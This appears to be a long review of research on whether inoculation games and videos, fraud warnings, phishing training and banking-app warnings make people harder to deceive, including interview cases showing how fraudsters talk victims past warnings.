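In the online game *Bad News*, players spread false news themselves using six techniques: discrediting opponents, emotional language, stirring up conflict between groups, impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. They try to gain followers and credibility, and the game rewards them for choosing the manipulative option. More than a million people have played it. Roozenbeek and van der Linden ran the first evaluation in 2019, with about 14,000 players who rated the reliability of the same real and invented headlines before and after playing. They rated the invented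 headlines as less reliable afterwards.

A game takes about fifteen minutes to play, so Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) tried short videos on five manipulation techniques, including scapegoating and attacks on a person's character. They found that viewers got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. When they showed two of the videos to people during ordinary YouTube use, those viewers also got better at recognising the techniques. Google has since run similar campaigns, one of which reached 21 million Germans.

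### Better judgement or more suspicion?

In a 2020 experiment by Clayton and colleagues, a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced people's belief in both false and true headlines. The main dispute in the field is whether inoculation avoids this problem.

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) re-analysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. The analysis treats each point on the rating scale as a possible cut-off between "true" and "false", and plots the share of true headlines rated above it against the share of false ones. The area under this curve measures discernment as the chance that a reader rates a random true headline above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

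By this measure the games mostly added suspicion, though figures that Seabrooke and colleagues collected for *Bad News* show how much the experiments differ.

| Experiment | Change in discernment (d) | Change in readiness to call headlines false (d) |
|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, about 14,000 players | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Online sample of 1,216 | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Indian sample of 1,002 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
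| Later online sample of 882 | 0.19 | −0.10 |

The largest gains may be overstated. In the first evaluation, the researchers had made up the false headlines, while the true ones had been widely reported, and players already rated the true ones near the top of the scale before playing. In the Indian experiment, everyone saw one set of headlines before playing and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test but reversed the order of the sets for half the participants, the gain disappeared. Their data were about ten times more likely if the game had no effect on discernment than if it had one.

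Some of the suspicion may not come from the games either. In one experiment, people who had not played *Bad News* also became more inclined to call headlines false on the second test (0.55), though much less so than people who had (1.40). *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, notes that studies can also make people more sceptical by showing them more false items than true ones. The Indian test had three false headlines for every true one, a much larger share than in typical news.

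By contrast, Simchon and colleagues' pooled analysis of games and videos found better discernment without extra suspicion. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls it a direct rebuttal of the first re-analysis and notes that discernment improved across the whole range of possible bias. So readers should benefit whether they are quick or slow to call something fake.

The two sides disagree less about discernment than their conclusions suggest. Seabrooke and colleagues recruited enough people to detect a gain of 0.30 reliably, but they would have needed about 1,300 participants instead of 150 to detect a gain of 0.10 just as reliably. Most of the gains in the better-designed experiments were below 0.20. A single experiment would often miss gains that small, while pooling dozens of experiments would reveal them. The best reading for now is that inoculation improves discernment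 slightly.

The disagreement about suspicion is harder to explain. Several of the game experiments found much more extra suspicion than extra discernment, yet the pooled analysis found no extra suspicion. It also included the video experiments, which may have diluted the effect. It also matters that both teams had already worked on the question. Sander van der Linden, who ran the first evaluation of *Bad News*, co-wrote the favourable analysis, and the two researchers who wrote the critical re-analysis had helped run the Indian test that found no effect.

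Readers should be wary of an older, still widely circulated meta-analysis in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that covered all kinds of inoculation against misinformation. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) corresponded with one of its authors and report serious concerns about it in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. Their concerns do not apply to the newer signal detection analysis.

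### From the test to the feed

Even a reliable gain in discernment might not help much if people use it only when asked. The YouTube study showed the videos to ordinary users but measured the result with a survey question about whether an invented post used a particular technique. The question reminds people to look for the technique, and they get no such reminder when scrolling through posts on their own.

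Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) removed the reminder in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. They built a simulated feed and told participants to use it as they would a real one. Partway through, participants watched either the inoculation video on emotional language, which is about 90 seconds long, or an unrelated video of similar length. The researchers then recorded how long people looked at each post and whether they liked or shared it.

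The researchers ran this experiment four times, with 3,832 people in total. In two versions the feed showed real tweets, and the inoculation video made almost no difference. The third version used invented posts from earlier inoculation experiments, some with emotional manipulation and some with other techniques. People who had seen the video shared the emotionally manipulative posts as often as everyone else. The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts only in the last version, where emotional language was the only kind of manipulation in the feed, and the effect was small (0.16).

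The results with real tweets may not show that the lesson failed, because people often use emotional language sincerely, and someone who keeps sharing a moving tweet may still have learned something. The third version is stronger evidence against inoculation, because experts had written its posts to be manipulative. It seems that people could apply the lesson when the feed kept repeating the example they had just seen, but not when other tricks were mixed in. Participants also had to watch the video to the end, which no advertiser can count on. However, the American Psychological Association's statement cites a study in which inoculation did reduce likes and shares in a simulated setting.

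Longer videos may do better. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) reports 13 surveys that tested videos about scapegoating, discrediting and taking things out of context. All three 50-second videos helped people tell manipulative from harmless content and make better decisions about what they would share. Cutting the videos to 20 seconds mostly removed the improvement in telling the two kinds of content apart, although people still got better at naming the technique. So naming a technique takes less teaching than using that knowledge to judge a post. Here too, the researchers measured what people said they would share, not what they shared.

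*Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) studied what people actually posted on Twitter/X, a much more relevant outcome than a survey answer. Researchers ran two advertising campaigns, showing a 30-second inoculation video to American users who had previously shared misinformation, and a video about children's learning to users with similar demographics and a similar record of sharing. The comparison is weaker than random assignment would have allowed, because users who look alike on those measures may still differ in other ways that affect what they post.

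### How long the protection lasts

The classic experiments provide almost no evidence about how long the effect of a forewarning lasts. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the appeal was due within 15 minutes of the warning. Only one experiment in their sample provided usable measurements of opinions two weeks later, and they excluded those because they had nothing to compare them with. Their results therefore apply to a warning about one particular appeal, given shortly before it arrives. The timing is much closer to that of a live alert than that of a leaflet or poster, so the results should not reassure anyone who relies on leaflets and posters.

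Inoculation researchers have paid more attention to fading, and they have borrowed the idea of a booster from vaccination, meaning a short repeat or reminder of the original lesson. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that boosters aimed at memory made the protection last longer. This suggests that protection fades partly because people forget the lesson, which is easier to address than a loss of motivation would be. Even very short boosters may help, since the study of 12 EU countries cites earlier work in which booster videos of about 15 seconds helped people detect manipulation.

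### An opponent who answers back

In all 17 studies behind Wood and Quinn's finding of resistance, the appeal was a written text or a recording, so the persuader could not answer objections. The same is true of the headlines, posts and videos in the inoculation research.

A live opponent can respond to a listener in ways the speakers in the experiments could not, and this could matter a great deal. Suppose he meets the student who has learned to answer the argument about graduates' earnings. He can grant her point and move on to employers, or to the reputation of her degree, until he finds an argument she cannot answer. He can ask who gave her the counterargument and what they stood to gain from it. He can also tell her that people will try to warn her off, so that she is prepared to resist their warnings. An ordinary salesperson can do all of this. Learning techniques instead of specific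 replies might help her, because there are fewer techniques than arguments, but Wang and colleagues' mixed feed suggests that people can fail to spot even a familiar technique when several are used together.

A live opponent can also take away the uninterrupted time people seem to need to resist persuasion. Researchers can easily give participants time to list counterarguments in a laboratory, but an opponent who keeps talking, asks questions and demands an answer interferes much like the filler tasks that eliminated the warning's effect.

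The experiments also dealt almost entirely with appeals that people were inclined to reject. Many harmful offers promise something the target already wants, such as a higher return on savings or a bargain on a car. In four studies, Wood and Quinn found that warning people of an appeal they already leaned towards had no significant effect on their opinions before the appeal was made (−0.10). Their main results on resistance after an appeal exclude such cases. People have no position to defend against an offer they would like to be true, so it is unclear what a warning would prompt them to rehearse.

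Finally, the participants had little to lose. They gave opinions about exams, bus fares and headlines, and lost no money if they were wrong. Higher stakes could make warnings work better, since people resisted much more on topics that mattered to them. They could also make warnings work worse, if fear and hurry keep people from thinking. The stakes are higher with scam emails, but the scammer can't answer objections until the victim replies, while a persuasive AI can answer every objection as it comes.

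## Do fraud warnings and training make people harder to deceive?

Fraud researchers can sometimes record whether people send money or click on a dangerous link. Several have run randomised trials in which real victims and employees received a warning or training before a fraudster contacted them. Some of these warnings and training programmes reduced payments to criminals by a worthwhile amount, while others had almost no effect.

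### Warning people who have already lost money

Criminals trade lists of people who have paid them once, so past victims keep receiving new offers. These victims also have an obvious reason to think that a warning applies to them.

*Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, from the Stanford Center on Longevity, describes an experiment by Scheibe and colleagues (2014). Elderly volunteers at a call centre run by AARP, an American organisation for older people, phoned past victims of telemarketing scams and warned each one about a particular type of scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant phoned the victims with a fake offer. The assistant told each person that they qualified for a federal stimulus grant and that a company would charge $279 to help them apply, then asked them to accept a package containing information and an invoice.

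People who had heard a warning, whether about this type of scam or a different one, were less likely than unwarned people to accept the package without reservations. The warning about the same scam produced more flat refusals, whereas the warning about a different scam produced more people who accepted the package but sounded sceptical. Someone who accepts sceptically may still refuse to pay the invoice, but a real scammer would have kept them talking.

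The warning about the same scam worked only at two weeks, while the warning about a different scam still worked at four. This is hard to explain, since both warnings teach the general lesson that callers lie, and the closer match should have lasted at least as long. The difference may be due to chance, and it would be unwise to design a campaign around it. It is also unclear from the experiment whether people became better at recognising scams or warier of all callers, because the assistant never made an honest offer.

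The best evidence that a warning can change what victims do with their money comes from a trial described in *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023). The US Postal Inspection Service intercepts payments mailed to scammers and later returns them to the senders, normally with a return-to-sender sticker and no explanation. In the trial, some households also got a letter saying that they had paid a scammer and that more scams might follow, and explaining how to recognise them. Others got the letter, a brochure urging them to help fight fraud, and four further mailings two weeks apart.

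Postal inspectors then watched for new payments to scammers over four months. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full campaign cut the share of victims who paid again by five percentage points in a trial of 2,253 people. *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* (Langton and DeLiema, 2025) gives the same result as a 22% reduction in risk. Together, the two figures imply that about 23% of the households without a warning paid again, compared with about 18% of those that got the full campaign.

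That means one household in twenty was spared another payment, for only the cost of printing and postage. The estimate is imprecise, as its p-value of 0.029 implies a plausible range from about 0.5 to 9.5 percentage points. The inspectors observed actual payments to criminals, but only those sent by post, so they would have missed a victim who switched to paying by telephone.

### A lesson that fades

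People who have never lost money to a scam may be less receptive to fraud warnings and training. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) tested a short lesson on a representative panel of nearly 2,000 American adults. One group watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, another read the same information, and a third got no lesson. The lesson covered five techniques scammers use: promising huge returns, posing as an expert, claiming many similar people have already invested, creating urgency, and offering a gift so the target feels obliged.

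Everyone then rated how likely they would be to invest, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely), in each of two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one. Three months later, half the people who had done the lesson got a reminder in whichever format they hadn't yet seen. Six months after the start, the researchers tested everyone again with a larger set of offers.

| Group | Fraudulent offers, straight after | Legitimate offer, straight after | Fraudulent offers, six months later |
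|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Text only | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Video only | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Text and video, three months apart | – | – | 5.2 |

(The first two columns for text and video include people who later got the reminder.)

The lesson had a large immediate effect, mostly by helping people tell frauds from legitimate offers. Interest in the frauds fell by more than two points, while interest in the legitimate offer fell by about half a point or less. Six months later, the benefit of a single lesson had disappeared. People who got the reminder were still about half a point less interested in the frauds than people who had no lesson, and were no less interested in legitimate offers.

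Burke and colleagues conclude that reminders make the effect last. But their design can't separate repetition from recency, because people who got the reminder took the final test three months after their latest lesson, while everyone else took it six months after their only one. A single lesson might have had the same half-point effect after three months. Either way, whoever runs the programme has to repeat the lessons to maintain the effect.

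Even with the reminder, people were more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers (5.2 versus 4.6). Unlike an honest broker, a fraudster can promise any return. The benefit was also concentrated among people who already knew more about finance or scored higher on cognitive tests. Six months later, in the third of the sample with the lowest cognitive scores, people who had only read the text rated their risk of losing money on the frauds lower than people who had never had a lesson did. All of these results concern what people said they would do with imaginary money.

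The effects of other kinds of training fade at a similar pace. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reviews earlier studies in which employees and students did better on security quizzes right after training but returned to their original scores four or five months later. In one study the gain disappeared within a month.

### Phishing training at work

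Many employers require annual security training and send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link in one of these emails lands on a page explaining the mistake. This is called embedded training, and it is based on the idea that people learn best just after getting something wrong.

Ho and colleagues tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, using ten different simulated phishing emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023. They randomly assigned employees to five groups. Four groups saw different training pages if they clicked on a link in the email, and the fifth saw only an error message. On average, the failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the training groups than in the fifth group.

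The content of the email mattered far more. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%.

| Email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
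| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the account login email by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that email anyway. It made no consistent difference to the vacation email, which was the most dangerous.

The average effect was small partly because most people never read the training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. Depending on the type of page, between 37% and 51% of visits ended immediately, although tracking blockers may account for some of these. People completed the training in 24% of visits.

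Another reason is that only employees who click get trained. About 10% clicked in a typical round, and only 56% had clicked at least once after eight rounds. The average effect of 1.7 points therefore includes many people who had never seen a training page. If the pages helped only those who saw them, the effect on that group must have been more than 3 points. The training pages therefore look somewhat more effective than the programme as a whole, but an employer is paying for the whole programme.

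Employees who completed an interactive page, which asked them questions about an example email, had 19% lower odds of failing later than employees who got an interactive page and didn't finish it. Employees who completed a plain-text page showed no such benefit. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive pages taught people something, because if completing a page only showed that an employee was careful, those who completed the text pages should have done better too. Their argument is weakened by the fact that finishing an interactive page takes more effort and fewer people did it, so the employees who finished one may have been more careful than those who finished a text page.

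The evidence on annual training is less direct because every employee had to take it. Ho and colleagues could only compare people who had completed it recently with people who had completed it long ago, and the two groups failed equally often. This could mean that the training helped everyone permanently or that it helped them very little. The second is more likely, since earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months.

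These findings agree with other randomised trials in workplaces. An earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect of embedded training. *Phishing in Organizations* reports an experiment in which warnings on suspicious emails cut clicks by about two-thirds, but employees who got embedded training failed more often than those who didn't. Staff there evidently made much better use of a warning on the email in front of them than of advice about future emails. Ho and colleagues also describe a later trial in which training worked no better than an email threatening consequences for the next failure. Much of training's effect may come from reminding people that phishing exists.

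### Large gains without a control group

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) report a much more encouraging result in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*. They sent more than 13,000 fake phishing emails over 12 months to about 1,300 employees of a European holding company. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work, which should have stopped people from just closing the training page. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

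The study had no untrained control group, so we don't know what the failure rate would have been without the course. The emails changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from zero to 36%. A drop from 8.5% to 4.2% could easily come from sending less convincing emails later in the year. The lowest rate, 2.8%, came in August, when most of the staff were on holiday. The comparison also uses only one month from before the training began.

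Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the employees who failed once never failed again, and attribute this to the immediate feedback. But few people would fail twice even if they learned nothing. Suppose every employee gets ten emails and has a 5.1% chance of failing each one, the average over the year. Then about 78% of those who fail at all would fail exactly once. The observed 70% is slightly lower, presumably because some people are more prone to clicking than others.

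New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about a quarter of the failures. Training might explain the difference, but so might familiarity with the company, since someone in their first week doesn't know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like. Mandatory training may still work better than voluntary training, though Ho and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that it doesn't. A company with 1,300 employees could test its mandatory training by leaving some of them untrained for a year.

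### Can a fake phishing email make things worse?

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns that a large American university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one campaign had a 20% chance of clicking in the next, compared with 9% for those who hadn't. Most of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this in two ways, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raises the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

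They suggest that clicking on a dangerous link emboldens employees when a friendly page appears and nothing bad happens. In support of this, people who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were slightly more likely to click again than people who left within 10 seconds.

Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the data can't show that the page itself did any harm. In the UC San Diego trial, employees in the control group who clicked saw an error message instead, and compared with that, the training page helped slightly. Clicking without consequences may make people careless, with a training page partly undoing the damage. The statistical adjustments may also have missed some lasting differences between people, in which case the true effect may be close to the bottom of the range.

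People who had clicked on one email were more likely to click on the next, especially if it used the same persuasive cues, such as urgency or an offer of money. An earlier click raised the chance of another by about 11 percentage points when the cues were identical, compared with about 4 points when the emails shared none. People's weakness for particular cues outweighed any extra help the lesson gave them against similar emails.

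Some pages seemed to work better. When the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and urged people to report suspicious messages, an earlier click had almost no effect on whether people clicked again. But the university gave that explanation only after emails that appealed to curiosity, and people were less likely to repeat that kind of mistake anyway. An employer could cheaply test which pages work better by assigning them at random.

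### Reading advice and practising

In *Spot the Scam*, Alberts, Espiritu and Castel (2026) asked 214 younger and older adults to judge 24 emails, half of them scams. A third of the participants then read a list of warning signs, such as a wrong sender address, misspellings, urgency, and requests to click on a link or give sensitive information. Another third read the list and practised finding the signs in three scam emails. The rest did neither. Everyone then judged 24 new emails.

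| Group, after training | Scams recognised | Honest emails recognised | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67% | 63% | 65% |
| Read the signs | 80% | 54% | 67% |
| Read and practised | 81% | 46% | 63.5% |

Both kinds of training made people more suspicious but no better at telling scams from honest emails, by the signal detection measures introduced earlier. People who had practised mistook more than half of the honest emails for scams and also became more confident in their answers. Alberts and colleagues point out that extra caution may still protect people, but someone who ignores a genuine fraud alert from their bank is worse off for it.

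In *Assessing Vulnerability to Social Security Scams*, Robb and Wendel (2021) got a much better result from practice. They randomly assigned a representative sample of Americans to one of four online programmes. Three involved only reading: advice on spotting impostors, the Social Security Administration's existing warnings, and, for comparison, information about internet addiction. In the fourth, people judged emails in a simulated inbox, where they could inspect the sender and links. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, reports that the practice took less than five minutes and that only people who did it were better at recognising scams in a test days later. They trusted genuine messages as much as before.

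The two studies gave people different things to practise. Participants in *Spot the Scam* looked for warning signs in emails that were all scams, so they never learned when a sign was harmless. Many honest emails, for example, ask people to click on a link. Robb and Wendel mixed scams with copies of genuine messages and told people after each one whether they had judged it correctly. One of the fakes came from socialsecurity.org, but the agency's real address is ssa.gov. Someone who learns to check the address can recognise honest emails as well as fake ones. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by comparing the two kinds of practice directly.

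The skill carried over to fake messages from a different organization, Amazon, but not from email to letters or text messages, and it faded with time. Checking the sender's email address is little help with a letter, so people may need separate training for each channel.

The mail campaign succeeded without any practice, probably because its recipients had an easier task. When every offer of a certain kind is worthless, a warning only has to make people refuse them all. Someone who has lost money to fake lotteries, for example, can safely throw away every letter that asks for a fee to release a prize. But a hospital employee can't delete every email about vacation or shared documents. People who get honest and dishonest messages that look alike have to learn to tell them apart, and reading a list of warning signs doesn't seem to teach them how.

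### Better lures

Attackers can undo the benefit of training by writing a more convincing email. At UC San Diego Health, a Microsoft shared-document email fooled 9% of recipients, and the vacation email fooled almost 22 percentage points more, a difference nearly thirteen times the average effect of training. Attackers can also keep trying. Fewer than 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but more than half had clicked at least once by the eighth, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails.

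An attacker may need only one password to get into an organisation. If an email would fool 100 of 1,000 employees, and training reduces that to 83, the attacker still gets in. The same reduction helps more among people protecting their own savings, because each person who resists keeps their money.

AI systems make good lures easier to produce. They can write without spelling mistakes in almost any language, which makes one of the most common warning signs useless, and they can tailor a message to its target. The most successful email in Tóth and colleagues' study imitated a notification from Jira, a program for tracking work. It addressed recipients by name and said a colleague had mentioned them. Only two of the study's 30 groups received it, but it fooled 36% of the people in them. Writing such a message used to require some knowledge of the company and a few minutes per victim. An attacker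 with an AI system can produce thousands, see which ones get clicks, and drop the rest.

None of these trials compared emails written by AI with emails written by people, and the university's campaigns ended in February 2020, before such systems were in wide use. AI's effect on the value of training therefore has to be inferred from the results with better lures. Based on the UC San Diego figures, a general improvement in lures would increase the number of people deceived by more than current training reduces it.

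Training would lose the least effectiveness where it teaches people to check things that better writing can't change, such as the sender's address. Even a flawless email about Social Security won't show an ssa.gov address unless the attacker has forged it or broken into a real account.

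## Why do people pay after being told it is a scam?

Training and leaflets warn people before a fraudster contacts them. Police forces, banks and shop assistants also warn people who are already paying one. By then the fraudster has usually had time to win the victim's trust, and may be on the telephone explaining the warning away. These later warnings can therefore fail, even though they ought to be more useful than general advice because they concern a real payment that the person can still stop.

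### Letters to people sending money abroad

In Western Australia, the police and the state's consumer agency set up Project Sunbird to warn people while they were being defrauded. Police searched financial records for people sending money to Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Togo and Sierra Leone, and identified suspected victims. The agency then wrote to tell them they might be victims of fraud, urge them to stop paying and invite them to get in touch. Anyone who kept paying got a second letter with more detail about the likely fraud. Many of the victims believed they were in a relationship with the person they were paying.

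The Conversation reported the results of 1,969 first letters sent between March 2013 and July 2014. Investigators compared each person's transfers in the three months before and after the letter. About 66% of recipients stopped sending money and another 14% sent less. Among people who received a second letter, 44% stopped and 33% sent less. If everyone who kept paying after the first letter got a second, about 81% of the original group stopped after one or two letters, and about 375 people were still paying.

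The project had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have stopped without a letter. Some victims run out of money or become suspicious on their own, and some fraudsters move on. In the American postal trial, about 77% of the households that got no warning sent no further payment, compared with the 66% of people who stopped after Sunbird's first letter. The comparison is loose, because someone in an online romance probably pays more regularly than someone who posts a cheque to a fake lottery, but a 66% stopping rate proves little by itself. The count also assumes that police picked the right people. Someone who was paying a genuine supplier in Ghana and stopped because the letter scared them would count as a success.

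Investigators could see only transfers to those five countries, and they checked only the three months after each letter. *Fraudsters change tactics as a crackdown cuts some losses* (Cross, 2016) reports interviews with victims, many of whom had paid into an Australian bank account, from which a middleman quickly moved the money abroad. Other fraudsters asked for transfers to countries outside the scheme or, according to police, for prepaid debit cards. The Australian accounts appealed to victims who knew that sending money overseas was risky, because a domestic transfer looked safer.

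Cross also quotes official figures for 2015, when 72% of people stopped sending money after a first letter and half after a second, but the total sent for romance and investment fraud fell by only 26%. New victims could account for the difference, as could a few people who went on sending large sums. The letters probably stopped some payments, but we can't tell how many from these figures. WA ScamNet's *Project Sunbird*, the state's own account of the scheme, acknowledges that victims often take a long time to convince. In 2013 one man gave a legally binding undertaking not to collect other people's money for the fraudsters. He broke it, and by 2015 he had sent them at least A$200,000 of other people's money.

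### Warnings in banking apps

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal tricks someone into sending them money by bank transfer. Passwords and security codes don't prevent it, because the customers make the payments themselves. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a review for Britain's payments regulator, puts the losses at around £0.5 billion a year across more than 180,000 victims. In 2024, purchase scams, such as the sale of goods that never arrive, made up 71% of cases. Investment scams made up 4% of cases but 32% of the money.

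A voluntary industry code introduced in 2019 required banks to show effective warnings when they identified a risk. *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*, an investigation by the British consumer group Which?, found that some banks asked what a payment was for and showed a matching warning, while others showed a general message about transfer fraud.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) used a mock banking app to test which designs prevent fraud. The researchers recruited 15,888 British adults, of whom 8,958 completed all three payment tasks: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. Each person saw a fraudulent version of one request, with clues that a careful reader could spot, and genuine versions of the other two. Participants earned rewards for paying the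 genuine requests and refusing the fraudulent one.

With the kind of warnings that British banks already used, 22% of people paid the fraudulent request. Messages that stressed the money at stake and appealed to social norms lowered that to about 18%, a relative reduction of 18%. The messages had no effect on the fake tax demand, perhaps because people feared the tax authority more than they feared losing money. They also had no significant effect when the fraud came third, after people had completed two payments. By then, people using the ordinary app had grown warier, and only 18% of them paid, compared with 27% when the fraud came first. That left fewer fraudulent payments for the messages to prevent.

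Prominent buttons for cancelling a payment, saving it for later or calling the bank worked much better. They worked best when the app showed warnings mainly on payments it classed as risky, cutting fraudulent payments by 81%. Without the buttons, targeting the warnings had no significant effect on fraud, but it raised the share of genuine payments people completed by 8 percentage points, probably because the app interrupted them less.

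| Version of the app | Paid the fraudulent request | Paid genuine requests | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% | 0.95 |
| Ordinary warnings, extra buttons | 10% | 43% | 1.11 |
| Targeted warnings, extra buttons | 4% | 50% | 1.75 |

The last column shows discernment, calculated from these rounded averages with the earlier measure and counting every refusal as a judgement that the request was a scam. By that measure, the buttons alone mostly made people more willing to abandon any payment. When the app also targeted its warnings, people became much better at picking out the scams to abandon, because the warnings identified which payments to doubt and the buttons made it easy to abandon them.

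People still completed fewer genuine payments than with the ordinary app. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent and the same percentages applied, customers would abandon about 390 genuine payments for every fraud they avoided. The actual harm is probably much smaller. Akesson and colleagues told participants at the start that some requests might not be genuine, which may have made them suspicious of everything. A real customer who postpones a genuine payment can also make it the next day.

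The experiment also had no fraudster on the telephone urging participants to pay. Participants had no history with the person they were paying and none of their own savings at stake. The researchers decided in advance which payments the app would class as risky, and even the less accurate version of the app erred only by flagging genuine payments. A real bank has to judge the risk partly from what the customer says, and the customer may be repeating a fraudster's lies, as Mr A did when he said he was paying his builder. A cancel button should help people who already have doubts, but it may do little for someone who thinks the payment is protecting their savings.

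### How fraudsters explain the warning

Which?'s *The Psychology of Scams* draws on interviews with 20 victims of authorised push payment fraud, held in the summer of 2022. One of them, Ruth, lost £9,000 after a man called claiming to work in her bank's fraud department. She asked how she could know he wasn't a fraudster, and he listed her recent transactions. He then talked her through the payment, telling her which screen would come next and what to press, including on the fraud warning. Each correct prediction, including that of the warning, probably made it easier to believe he worked for the bank.

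Aliyah, a 19-year-old student, lost £1,000 to a caller who told her to pay in instalments. He said that a warning would appear on the first payment, but that he would remove it for the next. The app didn't repeat the warning for someone she had just paid, so it looked to her as though he controlled her account. Bella's fraudster told her not to mention cryptocurrency in the payment reference because some countries restricted trading in it. This hid a clue from her bank while seeming to protect her investment.

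Someone who believes they are talking to their bank can easily mistake a fraud warning for a routine screen, or take it as further proof that criminals are after their money. Even a warning that describes the exact trick can fail. A Lloyds customer lost almost £33,000 in August 2019 after a text about a suspicious payment appeared on her phone between two genuine messages from the bank. Lloyds said it had warned her that it would never ask a customer to move money to another bank. She noticed a warning when she made the first payment, but the man on the phone quickly dismissed her concerns.

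Many of the victims had tried to check whether they were being scammed. Aliyah's caller had faked his number to match her bank branch's, and he invited her to look it up. Mark, who paid £550 for an iPad that never came, studied the profiles of the seller's reviewers, asked for shipping details and looked at the business address on an online map. Kevin quizzed a woman from a dating site about obscure 1980s bands, then asked her outright whether she was genuine. She said he was making her cry, and he felt guilty for asking.

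All three checked things the fraudster had supplied or could fake. Ruth discovered the truth only when she went to her branch on the Monday for an appointment that didn't exist. Lyla had received investment tips from her sister's hacked phone number, and found out when she next saw her sister in person. These checks worked because the fraudster couldn't interfere with them, but both women had already paid.

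The interviews help show why a clear, accurate warning can still fail, but twenty are too few to show how often this happens. Which? spoke only to people who had lost money, so the interviews leave out anyone a warning had saved. Which? was also campaigning for refunds at the time.

### Haste, secrecy and money already paid

Researchers now put much less weight on gullible personalities than on the situations fraudsters create. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of persuasion in which fear, excitement and time pressure make people rely on surface signs, such as an official-sounding voice, and pay less attention to the details. In one case it describes, a caller posing as a police officer threatened to arrest Daniel, a dentist, for missing jury duty unless he paid $400 in Apple gift cards. Daniel had in fact forgotten a jury summons. He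 paid, and was queuing to buy another $400 of cards when a shop assistant told him to hang up.

Haste matters because, as the laboratory experiments on forewarning suggest, people need undistracted time to resist persuasion. Oliver, whom Which? also interviewed, was rushing to a work meeting when a caller posing as a tax official told him he might go to prison. He sent £600, partly to get the caller off the phone. A button to postpone a payment could help in such a case, but only if the caller gives the victim a moment to consider it.

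Secrecy hides the scam from the people most likely to object. Aliyah's caller had her send her sister out of the room. Remi's fraudster offered an investment to just ten people, so Remi saw no reason to mention it to friends. Francesca hid an online romance because she thought her family would call her desperate. Katie's brother did find out about hers and messaged the man. The man then blocked Katie, and she realised he was a fraud, but she had already lost £4,000.

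Earlier decisions also make a warning harder to accept. Axiom Economics notes that some people have committed themselves to the purchase by the time they reach the payment screen, and want to get it over with. Which? uses cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs, to explain why victims push their doubts aside. Susan went to her bank to help a daughter who had supposedly lost her phone. She thinks the cashier asked whether the request was genuine, but she was sure it was. Someone who has been paying for months has more to give up by believing the warning, because it means the money is gone and the person they love may never have existed.

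A fraudster can also promise so much that paying seems worthwhile even to a victim who doubts the story. Suppose a victim is told that a final fee of £500 will release £50,000. A warning might cut the victim's confidence in the story from 50% to 5%. But a 5% chance of £50,000 is worth £2,500 on average, so paying the fee still looks like a good bet. To stop the payment, the warning would have to cut the victim's confidence to below 1%, and the fraudster can lower that threshold by promising a larger sum.

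Hanoch and colleagues' review describes Mr Lee, an 82-year-old retired engineer whose online girlfriend told him she would inherit $15 million once they married. He sent more than $900,000 in ten weeks to clear up the paperwork. His children took him to see the president of his bank and an FBI agent, who both told him it was a scam. He didn't believe them and set off to drive 1,000 miles to meet her.

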